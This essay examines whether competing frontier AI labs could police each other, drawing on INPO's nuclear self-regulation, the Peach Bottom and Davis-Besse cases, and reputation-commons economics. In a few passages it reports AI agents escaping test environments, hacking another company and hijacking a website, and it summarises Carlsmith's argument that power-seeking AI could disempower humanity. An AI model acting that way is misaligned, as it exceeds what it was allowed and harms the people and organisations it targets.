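# Market competition and self-policing in the AI industry

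## Why competing companies may fail to police each other

Self-policing means that the companies in an industry set safety rules for one another, check who complies and penalise those that do not. The best-known example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electric utilities founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant. Safety rules that a company writes only for itself do not count as self-policing, even if they are strict, because no other company can enforce them.

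Industries tend to turn to self-policing when their technology is complex, when few people outside the companies understand it, and when one company's mistake costs all the others money. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill gave this explanation in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report. It added that self-policing bodies supplement government oversight and cannot replace it.

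Artificial intelligence seems to meet these conditions. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI systems. These labs now build agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, often with access to computers and the internet. An agent is doubtful if its developer has unresolved evidence that it may behave unsafely, for example if it broke out of a closed test environment and the developer doesn't yet know why. Such a case is plausible, since *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that hacked another company and hijacked a public website.

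The labs may struggle to jointly hold such agents back because they compete for customers, investors and researchers. The nuclear utilities, by contrast, did not compete for customers for decades. The Homeland Security Newswire article, written after the heads of three labs had called for a slower pace, argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientists may, as they did at the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA technology.

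### Private gain and shared loss

A lab that has doubts about an agent has a reason to release it and a reason to wait. The reason to release it is the first-mover gain, which is the profit, customers, capital and staff that a lab wins by deploying before its rivals. For instance, a lab whose programming agent reaches the market two months early may sign up large firms that then build their own software around it and are reluctant to switch.

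A lab has reason to wait partly because it risks legal liability and lost business, and partly because any one company can damage the industry's shared reputation, which is the trust that customers, officials and investors place in the industry as a whole. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan spurred Germany to give up nuclear power, though German utilities had no part in the accident (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Companies in this position are "hostages of each other", the phrase Joseph Rees used as the title of his book on American nuclear safety.

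Shared reputation has an awkward property. If one lab's agent causes a disaster, every lab loses business, so the careless lab bears only part of the damage. If its rivals are careful, on the other hand, customers extend some of their trust to the careless lab as well. Enjoying the benefit of others' precautions while skipping one's own is free-riding. A lab free-rides when it drops a month of safety tests and sells its agent on the good name that its rivals' better-tested agents have earned. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the temptation to be strong among frontier labs, because a lab could push most of the cost of an accident onto its competitors. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and his remedy is compulsory insurance.)

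The risk of a large shared loss makes each lab want the others to be careful, but it does not by itself make any one lab careful. Labs therefore have a motive to set up a body with the power to punish carelessness.

### Where deployment incentives enter the argument about AI catastrophe

Whether such a body could work matters to a well-known argument that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the argument in six steps: (1) by 2070 it will become feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform people at tasks that confer power; (2) there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that merely look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in ways nobody intended; (5) the problem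 will grow until humanity as a whole loses power; and (6) that would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 raised it above 10. He bases the second step mainly on usefulness, because much of the work people want done seems to call for a planning agent. An industry body would not change that, but it could affect whether developers release a system that will in fact seek power. Carlsmith lists profit, prestige and the need to keep up with a competitor among the reasons to release one, and the legal, regulatory and reputational consequences of harm as reasons not to. He also describes a spiral in which one developer's risk-taking pushes its rivals to take more risk, which then pushes the first developer further. Labs that policed each other well might stop that spiral. If competition prevents them from doing so, other checks, such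 as law and liability, will have to do more to restrain developers.

### The argument from competition

The case against relying on the labs' mutual restraint runs as follows.

1. American nuclear utilities policed each other with success, and for decades they did not compete for customers.
2. Their self-policing held because each utility stood to lose more from an accident anywhere in the industry than it could gain by neglecting safety at its own plants.
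3. Frontier labs compete directly for customers, investors and researchers.
4. A frontier lab therefore gains more by releasing a doubtful agent early than a utility gained by neglecting a precaution.
5. So self-policing among frontier labs should fail.

The utilities did not compete because they typically held territorial monopolies, which are exclusive rights to serve the customers of one region, usually at prices that a public commission approves. A utility that skimped on maintenance might save money, but it could not take its neighbour's customers. AI labs can take customers from each other. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Mark Thomas, 2026) describes how a company that invests more in safety deploys its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors it needs to pay for the next generation of models.

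The last line of the argument does not follow from the one before it. Suppose that going first is worth ten times as much to a lab as cutting a corner was to a utility. Self-policing might still hold if an accident would also do the lab more than ten times as much damage as it would have done the utility. The conclusion follows only if the shared loss in AI has not grown in proportion to the private gain, and nothing in the nuclear case is evidence for or against this.

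### Two replies

Specialists disagree about how much AI labs could do to police each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts and includes anonymous comments from some of them. One expected the pressures seen in the car and chemical industries to be stronger in AI because of its "winner-take-all dynamics". Another thought developers could easily make the race less intense, for example by forming a mutual (an insurance company owned by its policyholders) and policing each other through it. Each comment is one person's opinion, and the study's size gives it no extra weight.

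Optimists like the second expert can point out that companies in competitive industries have policed each other too. Thomas cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 competing American brokerage firms and can bar a firm from the business. The chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985, after the Bhopal disaster. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the industry's American trade association can expel members that do not comply. Carlsmith makes the broader point that the pharmaceutical industry has competition and first-mover advantages but has had no race to the bottom on safety.

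These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. American law requires brokers to join FINRA, and a government agency approves its rules, so FINRA shows what competitors will do under compulsion. Carlsmith tentatively credits the drug companies' conduct to market forces, regulation and legal liability, none of which is self-policing. Responsible Care comes closest to something the labs could set up on their own. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists it with INPO as an example of industry self-regulation, but adds that the success of such schemes varies a great deal by industry. If competitors turned out to succeed only with government backing, the argument from competition would still hold as a narrower prediction about labs left to themselves.

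Another reply is that an AI accident would hurt every lab, perhaps so badly that no head start is worth the risk. The oil spill commission took a similar view of the oil industry, whose members do compete. It wrote in *Changing Business as Usual* that the entire industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, depends on its "lowest-performing members". Trout imagines an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, after which the whole AI industry could contract or collapse.

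The obvious difficulty is free-riding, since the lab that takes a risk bears only part of the resulting harm. Labs also differ in how far ahead they can plan. Trout observes that start-ups running at enormous losses probably worry more about falling behind competitors than about a rare disaster. A company that expects to fail unless it releases a product has little future reputation to protect. Before 1979, an accident at one nuclear utility could already hurt all the others, yet the utilities founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident that year. AI companies may likewise not act on a shared danger until an accident makes it vivid, which is worrying if the first accident is very large.

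### What evidence would bear on each premise

How much the utilities compete has changed over time. James Ellis was INPO's president when he appeared before the oil spill commission in 2010, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015) asked why other industries could not copy the model. He listed several differences, including that utilities are regional and face less competition, "though trends are changing". The argument can be tested on utilities that began to compete. If they kept their plants as safe as before and stayed as loyal to INPO, then competition matters less than the argument supposes.

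It is much harder to establish why nuclear self-policing held, because the utilities had so much else in common. Ellis also listed a single transforming accident, nearly identical technology, and an absence of trade secrets. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, summarising the oil spill commission, noted that only 26 utilities, at 66 sites, were involved. Trout stresses that the federal regulator could revoke a licence when pressure from other companies was not enough. Any of these might explain INPO's success just as well as the lack of competition does.

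Like the utilities, frontier labs are few, perhaps a dozen by Thomas's estimate, but unlike them, the labs guard their training methods closely and have no comparable regulator. If secrecy is what stops labs from policing each other, they might get around it with inspectors bound to confidentiality, and the race between them could go on, but inspectors alone will not help if the obstacle is competition.

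People in the nuclear industry do talk as if the shared loss motivates them. Claims Journal (2010) quoted Marvin Fertel, president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, crediting INPO with helping to ensure that no company does anything to hurt the industry as a whole. Such statements show what executives say their motive is, but better evidence would come from cases in which the shared loss varied and the companies stayed the same. The oil spill commission's *Changing Business as Usual* describes one. American electric utilities also produce coal ash, a toxic waste, and when political opposition blocked regulation of it, they relied on an industry group's voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. Utilities can evidently fail at self-policing too, so a lack of competition was not enough for success. A defender of the argument can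 answer that a coal-ash spill never threatened every utility's business the way a meltdown did. That answer, if correct, would strengthen the claim that shared loss held INPO together.

New nuclear reactor companies also appear to be free-riding. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though an accident at any of them would presumably hurt the whole industry. This is weak evidence for now, because most of the new companies have never built a reactor and three of the nine indicated that they might yet join. An adviser to one of the three, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully.

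Whether frontier labs compete at the expense of safety depends on the kind of fault. Trout argues that rivalry should make labs work hard on frequent, visible failures such as invented facts, because customers will not pay for an unreliable product. But a lab gains no clear market advantage from guarding against rare catastrophes. The argument that competition weakens safety is therefore strongest for agents whose suspected fault would rarely show. It also matters what labs would have to give up, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that companies can agree not to compete on safety investment while still competing in research and development.

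To measure what a company itself gains from releasing early, researchers would need to know how many customers an early release wins, how long they stay, and how much of the benefit disappears if every lab waits. They would then have to compare that gain with estimates of how much an accident harms the company's rivals.

The labs' own conduct is the most direct evidence for or against the conclusion, but it can be ambiguous. A lab that shelves a doubtful agent on its own may only be protecting its reputation. Evidence of self-policing would be a rule that several labs share and a penalty imposed on one of them. A release that goes wrong would also be inconclusive, because labs can fail without being greedy. Trout cites the unilateralist's curse, in which several well-meaning actors each decide alone, on imperfect information, whether to take a risky step, and the chance that at least one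 of them misjudges it rises with their number. Labs with no commercial motive would face the same problem, so they too would have reason to check each other's judgement before a release.

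## How American nuclear utilities police each other

A presidential commission investigated the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. Its first recommendation to the utilities was that they set and police their own standards, in addition to obeying stricter federal rules. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, two months after the commission reported.

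Ellis attributes the start to one strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power, and to an ultimatum that every utility with a reactor had to join. All of them did. They already had reason to fear for their investments, because American utilities ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97, some of them before the accident.

INPO is a non-profit in Atlanta funded by its members' dues. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Most of its board members are utility chief executives, so INPO's president answers to the people whose plants INPO inspects. Place, an INPO vice president, told Gallier that these executives expect INPO to be demanding of them.

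### Inspections, grades and the closed meeting

INPO inspects every plant site about once every two years. *Changing Business as Usual*, the oil spill commission's chapter, describes the routine as of 2011. A team has about twenty people, of whom a third are permanent inspectors, a third are utility staff on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest join for that one inspection from utilities other than the one under review. They spend two weeks on data the plant sent ahead, two weeks at the plant, and one or two weeks on the report. At the plant they watch crews work through simulator exercises, look at maintenance and training, and observe a start-up or shutdown if they can. They don't use a checklist, because INPO thinks that would teach the plant's staff to tick boxes.

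The inspectors on loan from other utilities know from their jobs what a well-run control room looks like, and they take ideas back to their own plants. An AI lab that copied this practice would have to let a rival's engineers watch it test the agents it has doubts about.

After the inspection, the plant replies in writing with the steps it will take. INPO posts any lesson useful to other plants on a private website, without naming the plant inspected. It gives weak plants extra visits and help. It also grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011, about 40 per cent of plants had a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

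Only the chief executives and the site's managers learn the results. Once a year, usually in November, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out the grade of every site. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, by a consultant who once worked for the nuclear operator Exelon, describes the session as a forced ranking from best to worst. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the grade on the spot. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant and knew less about its coal plants. Getting chief executives to pay that kind of attention is probably a large part of what the meeting achieves.

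INPO also relies on sanctions, meaning penalties that an industry body can impose on a member, and the most important one works through insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer that the utilities own. It covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying power elsewhere during a long outage, and it insures only members of INPO. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, so a utility that left INPO would struggle to keep its reactors running. Ellis lists insurance rates among the things that hold members to account. (Trout would like AI developers to have a specialised mutual too.)

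The remaining threat is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO's staff meet with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and they tell the agency if they find serious problems at a particular plant.

### Peach Bottom

The best-documented case of INPO confronting a stubborn member concerns Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the company's directors on 11 January 1988, marked private and confidential. The letter reached the public record through Philadelphia Electric's president, Austin (1988), who forwarded it to the NRC at Pate's request.

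The warnings began in December 1984, when INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. They told Austin and the chief executive, Lee Everett, that supervisors throughout the plant were unwilling to confront poor work. Plant managers suspected that someone above them would overrule them if they enforced high standards. INPO returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to Everett that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". According to the *Peach Bottom chronology* by TMIA, a local campaign group, there were 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved the performance of personnel.

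Everett's managers took the findings defensively, so Pate wrote again. In March 1986 the plant's operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar errors had already happened at other plants, but Philadelphia Electric hadn't trained its operators to learn from them. Pate went to Philadelphia to raise this with Everett and Austin in private. The NRC also criticised sloppy work and complacency in a report that June, and its chairman met Everett privately in November. After inspecting again in October, INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

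A report from six General Electric engineers, rather than from either body's inspectors, led the NRC to close the plant. The company had hired the engineers in late 1986 to make its control-room crews more professional. They saw how the operators behaved, complained to management without success, and then told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. People the company later interviewed described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

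Management and Pate then argued over who was to blame. Management said Peach Bottom was an exception, since Limerick, the company's other nuclear plant, had done well. Pate blamed head office. In August he told a committee of the board that the company's approach to running reactors had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. Austin replied in September that an outside consultancy had found the problems to be unique to the plant. The next day the consultancy's president told Pate that the problems originated at head office, and that he had made this clear to both executives weeks before.

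INPO inspected again that month and rated the plant 5 again. When its team presented more findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why he was still hearing about problems when he had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO read its interviews about the sleeping operators, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety body had a right to know.

Pate's letter called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". It said the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but had held nobody at head office accountable. Pate supplied a copy for every director and asked the company to send others to NEIL, to the utilities that owned shares in the plant, and to the NRC's chairman. These readers had powers over Philadelphia Electric that INPO lacked. The directors could replace the management, NEIL insured the plant,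 and the NRC would decide when it could restart.

In his covering note, Austin wrote that the letter raised no new issues of substance, but he accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management. Two weeks later, Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* listed four root causes, including head office's failure to see how serious the problems were becoming. By then the company had replaced most of the plant's leadership. Of the top sixteen line managers, seven came from outside the company and only three from the plant's old organisation. Everett and Austin left their posts in 1988, and the plant restarted in 1989.

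Rees calls INPO's system communitarian regulation, in which the utilities form a small community with its own morality and pressure from the others keeps each member in line. Peach Bottom fits only in part. INPO's diagnosis was right from the start, and Pate was willing to go over a chief executive's head. Yet the plant kept running for more than a year after its first rating of 5, although *Changing Business as Usual* says that a 5 triggers a shutdown. The company also submitted its plan for reforming head office in November 1987, two months after the NRC's commissioners rejected its earlier account in a public meeting. Peer pressure seems to have had little effect on Everett until the regulator closed his plant.

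### What the territorial monopolies contributed

Philadelphia Electric had a territorial monopoly throughout this period, so a lack of rivals does not make a company careful. But it may make a careless company easier to correct, because safety costs the company less.

A utility with a territorial monopoly charges prices that let it recover its costs and earn a return on what it has invested. In simplified form, the yearly revenue that a state commission allows is

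R = C + D + rB

where C is operating costs, D is depreciation, r is the permitted rate of return, and B is the value of the utility's investments after depreciation. Suppose a utility buys a $10 million back-up pump that will last twenty years, and the commission permits a return of 10 per cent. In the first year customers pay an extra $0.5 million for depreciation and $1 million for the return, and the shareholders make money on the pump. A lab that holds back an agent for two months to investigate a fault has no commission to raise its prices, and its customers can go elsewhere in the meantime.

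This protection has gaps. A commission can refuse to let a utility pass on costs that the commission considers imprudent. Prices also stay fixed between reviews, so a utility that cuts maintenance before the next review keeps the saving. Even so, a chief executive whom INPO told to hire more supervisors could usually expect customers to pay for them eventually.

A utility with a monopoly also has few reasons to hide safety know-how. If a utility in Georgia works out how to stop a valve from sticking and tells a utility in Michigan, it loses no customers. Companies that compete may need more persuading to share what they know. Place told Gallier that INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements with some new reactor developers, who want to protect their designs. But competitors can still help each other. Reliabilityweb reports that an Exelon engineer spent a week in 2006 advising a plant that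 belonged to Entergy, a competitor.

### Other explanations for INPO's success

Most of the conditions that might explain INPO existed before 1979, when the utilities had no such body. They had territorial monopolies and similar reactors, and from 1975 the NRC regulated them. That year Congress even amended the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, to make every reactor owner help compensate the victims of a large accident at any plant. Each would pay up to $5 million per reactor once ordinary insurance ran out.

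This mutual liability did not lead the utilities to inspect each other. The sum each could owe was small compared with the cost of a reactor, and a large accident may have seemed too unlikely to plan for. The utilities began inspecting each other after the accident at Three Mile Island put all their plants in political danger. Even that accident did not trigger the payments, because ordinary insurance covered the claims. If AI labs are similar, a law that makes them share one another's liabilities may do little unless the sums are large enough to worry chief executives before anything goes wrong.

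The accident therefore explains why INPO began when it did. It explains less well why INPO has lasted more than four decades, although Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 must have reminded the industry of the danger.

The small number of members probably helped the system survive. Twenty-six chief executives can meet in one room, and they can each remember whose company ranked lowest the year before. An industry with thousands of companies could not put the same pressure on its weakest members. The heads of the frontier AI labs could meet in the same way.

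Similar technology also helped. When reactors are nearly alike, an operator's error at one plant is a warning to the rest, which is why Pate was so troubled that Peach Bottom's operators had not learned from earlier control-rod mistakes elsewhere. Similar reactors also make grades easier to compare, so a chief executive can't easily dismiss a low grade by claiming that his reactor is a special case. Philadelphia Electric still tried something close to that when it set Peach Bottom apart from Limerick.

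NEIL gives INPO a sanction that works even on executives who feel no shame. But Peach Bottom is a reason not to expect too much of insurers. As a condition of its insurance, Philadelphia Electric instructed INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL every evaluation of its reactors. NEIL was entitled to the reports for more than two years before the shutdown, yet the plant kept getting worse. An insurer can refuse cover or charge more, but withdrawing cover from a working plant is drastic, and a somewhat higher premium may not be enough to change a large company's behavior.

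The NRC, the government regulator, can punish a company that ignores INPO. At Peach Bottom it closed the plant, rejected the company's first explanation and controlled the restart. Its power also gives utilities a reason to cooperate with INPO in ordinary times, since a plant that satisfies INPO is less likely to get into trouble with the government. The two bodies are also formally linked through staff training. Federal rules require training programmes for plant staff, and the NRC relies on INPO to accredit them and checks the accreditation process each year.

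Nobody can separate these influences cleanly, because every American nuclear utility joined INPO and answered to the same regulator. Still, Peach Bottom suggests that territorial monopolies helped self-policing, while having a regulator behind INPO was closer to a necessity. If so, the AI labs' lack of a comparable regulator is at least as serious an obstacle to self-policing as the competition between them.

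### What improved, and how much of it was INPO's doing

American reactors run far more reliably than they did in 1979. The usual measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a reactor generates as a share of what it would generate at full power all year. Claims Journal reported that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and that the capacity factor was above 90 per cent in the three years to 2010. *Update on the Industry* (Neill, 2026), a presentation by the industry's policy organisation, reports that it has averaged more than 90 per cent since 1999.

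Unplanned shutdowns also became rare. Ellis told the oil spill commission in 2010 that a typical plant in the early 1980s had a capacity factor of 63 per cent and seven automatic shutdowns a year. By 2010, he said, a typical plant had a capacity factor of 92 per cent and no automatic shutdowns, and its workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. Reliabilityweb reports a rate of 0.09 worker accidents per 200,000 hours worked in 2010.

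More recent figures on safety events come from INPO. In 2020 it set out to halve within ten years the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors of more serious ones. Place told Gallier that the industry has beaten its target every year. Nearly 70 per cent of stations now need only INPO's lightest level of monitoring, and INPO wants 90 per cent by 2030. Because INPO both defines these categories and collects the data, outsiders largely have to trust its account of the trend.

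The timing of the improvement suggests that INPO was not its only cause. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the national capacity factor was 56 per cent in 1980, 58 per cent in 1985, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. It hardly rose during INPO's first five years, and most of the gain came in the 1990s. Peach Bottom suggests that INPO needed time to build its authority, but other things changed over the same period. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, some poor plants closed for good, operators gained experience, refuelling took less time, and towards the end of the 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition. The accident also partly explains the low starting point, because reactors stood idle while their owners made changes that the NRC had ordered.

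The capacity factor is an imperfect guide to safety. Good maintenance raises it by preventing breakdowns, but postponing an inspection that would require a shutdown also raises it.

No American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. This is the most important result, but also the hardest to interpret. In that time, the country's roughly 100 reactors have accumulated about 4,700 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the probability of having none in that time would be under 1 per cent. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the probability would be a little over 60 per cent, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be about 95 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against a rate as high as 1 in 1,000, but we can't tell from it whether INPO has made a meltdown ten times less likely.

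### Secrecy and the corrosion at Davis-Besse

INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential so that plant staff will speak freely to inspectors. Critics object that people who live near a reactor can't find out if the operator's peers consider it badly run. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued to obtain INPO reports from the NRC's files, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret.

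Secrecy also makes INPO hard to evaluate. By 2011 at least 80 per cent of plants were getting one of the top two grades, which could mean that plants had improved or that the graders had become lenient. The fullest public record is of Peach Bottom, where private persuasion had already failed. If INPO has quietly corrected dozens of other plants, hardly anyone outside the industry would know.

The most damaging evidence against INPO comes from Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers there discovered that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a cavity about the size of a football. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, as Three Mile Island did.

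The leak had lasted for years, and INPO inspected plants every two years, so its inspectors must have visited while the steel was corroding. The industry had known since the 1980s that leaking coolant could corrode a reactor vessel, but sharing that lesson evidently did not guarantee that every plant acted on it. INPO later put more weight on attitudes to safety, and in 2004 it published principles requiring plants to make safety their overriding priority.

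The government backstop did not work well either. Inspectors had found cracks in the lids of similar reactors, and in the autumn of 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year so that its owner, FirstEnergy, could check for cracks there. FirstEnergy asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced this decision. Even without the threat of losing customers to a better-run plant, FirstEnergy had a reason to want the delay, because an idle reactor was expensive.

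The NRC is now preparing to rely on the industry more. POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026) quotes the head of the Nuclear Energy Institute as saying that changes to federal oversight will cut routine inspections by 40 per cent. In the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a transcript of a public discussion, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, justified changes to its programmes by citing the fleet's high performance, which he credited partly to INPO. Nieh has worked for a utility and for INPO, so he knows the system well but may also be inclined to trust it. Fewer routine inspections will give the NRC fewer chances to find another problem like the one at Davis-Besse if INPO's inspectors miss it.

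## How one company's accident damages its rivals

An accident at one company can hurt its rivals by frightening customers, officials, investors and insurers. It can also help them if customers switch to them from the company at fault. AI labs have a financial reason to police each other only if they would lose more from a rival's accident than they would gain.

King, Lenox and Barnett set out the standard theory in *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (2002). A commons is a shared resource that any of its users can damage, such as a fishery. A fisherman who overfishes keeps all of his extra catch but leaves fewer fish for everyone who fishes there. Similarly, a chemical company that skips an inspection keeps all the money it saves, but if its plant explodes, the public becomes warier of every chemical company.

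When outsiders can't judge each company separately, an accident at one lowers their opinion of all of them. If they can, each company earns its own reputation and there is no shared reputation to protect. Outsiders may also punish companies together because a single rule is easier to administer. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives the example of American water pollution rules, which often treat a whole industry alike.

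A company in this position can try to stand out from its rivals or join them in raising standards. Standing out is difficult. Yue and Ingram point out in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* that Nike, Gap and Starbucks suffered from the backlash over working conditions in their industries, though all three offered better conditions than their competitors. Activists often prefer to target responsible companies because they are more likely to give in. A lab that is unusually open about its agents' faults could attract criticism for the same reason.

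Cooperating with rivals is difficult too, because the companies that outsiders confuse most easily are usually the closest competitors. After a 1995 scandal over a sweatshop in El Monte, California, some clothing companies tried to form an alliance against sweatshops. The efforts failed because competitors suspected that the motive was commercial.

### Customers, officials and investors

Customers usually know little about how carefully a company works. When news broke of contaminated spinach in the United States, sales of all salad products fell, including those of companies with no contamination.

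A shared reputation can discourage carelessness as well as encourage it. *The benefit of collective reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2019) models two firms whose customers cannot tell them apart. In the long run, each firm is tempted to free-ride on the other's investment in quality, but in the short run the shared name weakens the temptation to "milk" a good reputation by cutting quality while customers still trust the brand.

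Competition seems to make reputation a weaker safeguard. In a review of the economic literature, Trout notes that reputation can partly make up for what customers don't know about a product's safety. But it does this less well as the number of competitors grows or their products become more alike, whether or not the companies share a reputation.

Officials can do more damage than customers because a company can replace lost buyers but can't opt out of a law. The American government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. Rust and Rothwell (1995) report in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* that after the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suddenly and permanently tightened its safety regulation of nuclear utilities, and state commissions more often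 refused to let them recover their operating costs. The utilities' territorial monopolies therefore protected them less after the accident.

The Three Mile Island accident caused only some of the nuclear industry's later troubles. Koomey's *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* argues that nuclear power already faced serious economic obstacles. Utilities would probably have cancelled some of their planned reactors anyway, so the total cost of cancelled reactors overstates the loss the accident caused across the industry.

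Investors and insurers may react before customers or officials do. In December 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. An insurance broker said afterwards that the disaster had given underwriters "an excuse to say no". Underwriters became wary of any operation that involved chemicals, even one that posed no hazard to the public.

Lenders can also fail to distinguish between companies after an accident. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, studied the extra interest that investors demand for holding a riskier bond. They found an effect across the whole electricity industry, independent of nuclear generation, so lenders apparently reassessed even utilities without reactors.

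### When rivals gain from an accident

Suppose two AI labs each have 100 business customers, and one lab's agent causes an accident. Of the twenty customers who then leave that lab, fourteen move to the rival and six stop using agents. The accident also scares some of the rival's own customers. If fewer than fourteen of them leave, the rival still gains customers overall. But if officials then ban the kind of agent both labs sell, the rival loses all its customers, including the new ones.

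Yue and Ingram describe both effects among American brewers. When one state banned alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighbouring states. But after too many of a state's neighbours passed bans, the number of its own breweries fell, because brewing itself had lost legitimacy.

How much an accident hurts rivals depends largely on whether people blame the company or the technology. They are more likely to blame the technology if they don't understand it. Barnett and King quote the risk researchers Slovic and Weber, who observed that a train wreck can kill many people without causing wide alarm, because trains are familiar. A small accident at a genetics laboratory can have far greater social consequences if people see it as a sign of worse to come. At least for now, AI agents are closer in familiarity to a genetics laboratory than to a train.

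The effect on rivals also depends on whether customers can switch. Because utilities had territorial monopolies, the other nuclear utilities shared the damage from Three Mile Island without gaining any customers. By contrast, a firm that stops trusting OpenAI's agents can buy Anthropic's or Google's. Competition may therefore give each lab more reason to be careful but less reason to police its rivals.

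But customers don't always switch when they can. Barnett and King cite a study of car and drug recalls in which General Motors lost more value after a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did. A drug recall by one pharmaceutical company reduced the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by 1 per cent. Investors evidently expected the harm to rivals to outweigh any sales the rivals gained.

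### What share prices show

Economists usually measure this kind of damage with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved over a few days and compare this with how the shares did move after the accident. Adding up the daily differences gives the cumulative abnormal return:

cumulative abnormal return = sum of (actual return − expected return)

If a company's shares fall by 2 per cent in a week when they would normally have risen by 1 per cent, the cumulative abnormal return is about −3 per cent.

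Three Mile Island was an early subject for such studies. Hill and Schneeweis (1983), cited by Barnett and King, found that a portfolio of all electric utilities lost value after the accident. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) reports larger falls for utilities that relied more on nuclear power, had regulatory trouble or ran reactors near cities. Shareholders evidently distinguished between utilities to some degree, even if lenders did not.

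Two weeks before the accident, the NRC ordered five working reactors to shut down while it re-examined their safety standards, according to *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors*. Some of what looks like a reaction to the accident may have been a reaction to that order. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* warns that using cumulative abnormal returns may have misled Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*.

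A fall in share prices also doesn't prove that investors will demand higher returns from then on. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* examines this through beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market:

β = ρ × (σ of the share ÷ σ of the market)

Here ρ is the correlation between the share's returns and the market's, and σ is the variability of returns. After the accident, nuclear utilities' returns became more variable but less correlated with the market, and the two changes offset each other. An investor who held a wide range of shares therefore had little reason to demand a higher return from utilities, but could still have lost money when utility shares first fell.

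In Germany, officials clearly caused part of the damage. Schug's *The financial impact of the Fukushima reactor meltdown on the stock returns* estimated that shareholders of three German nuclear companies lost €6.94 billion. Part of the fall followed Chancellor Merkel's announcement of her government's response. The companies could not have made up for these losses by taking customers from the Japanese utility at fault.

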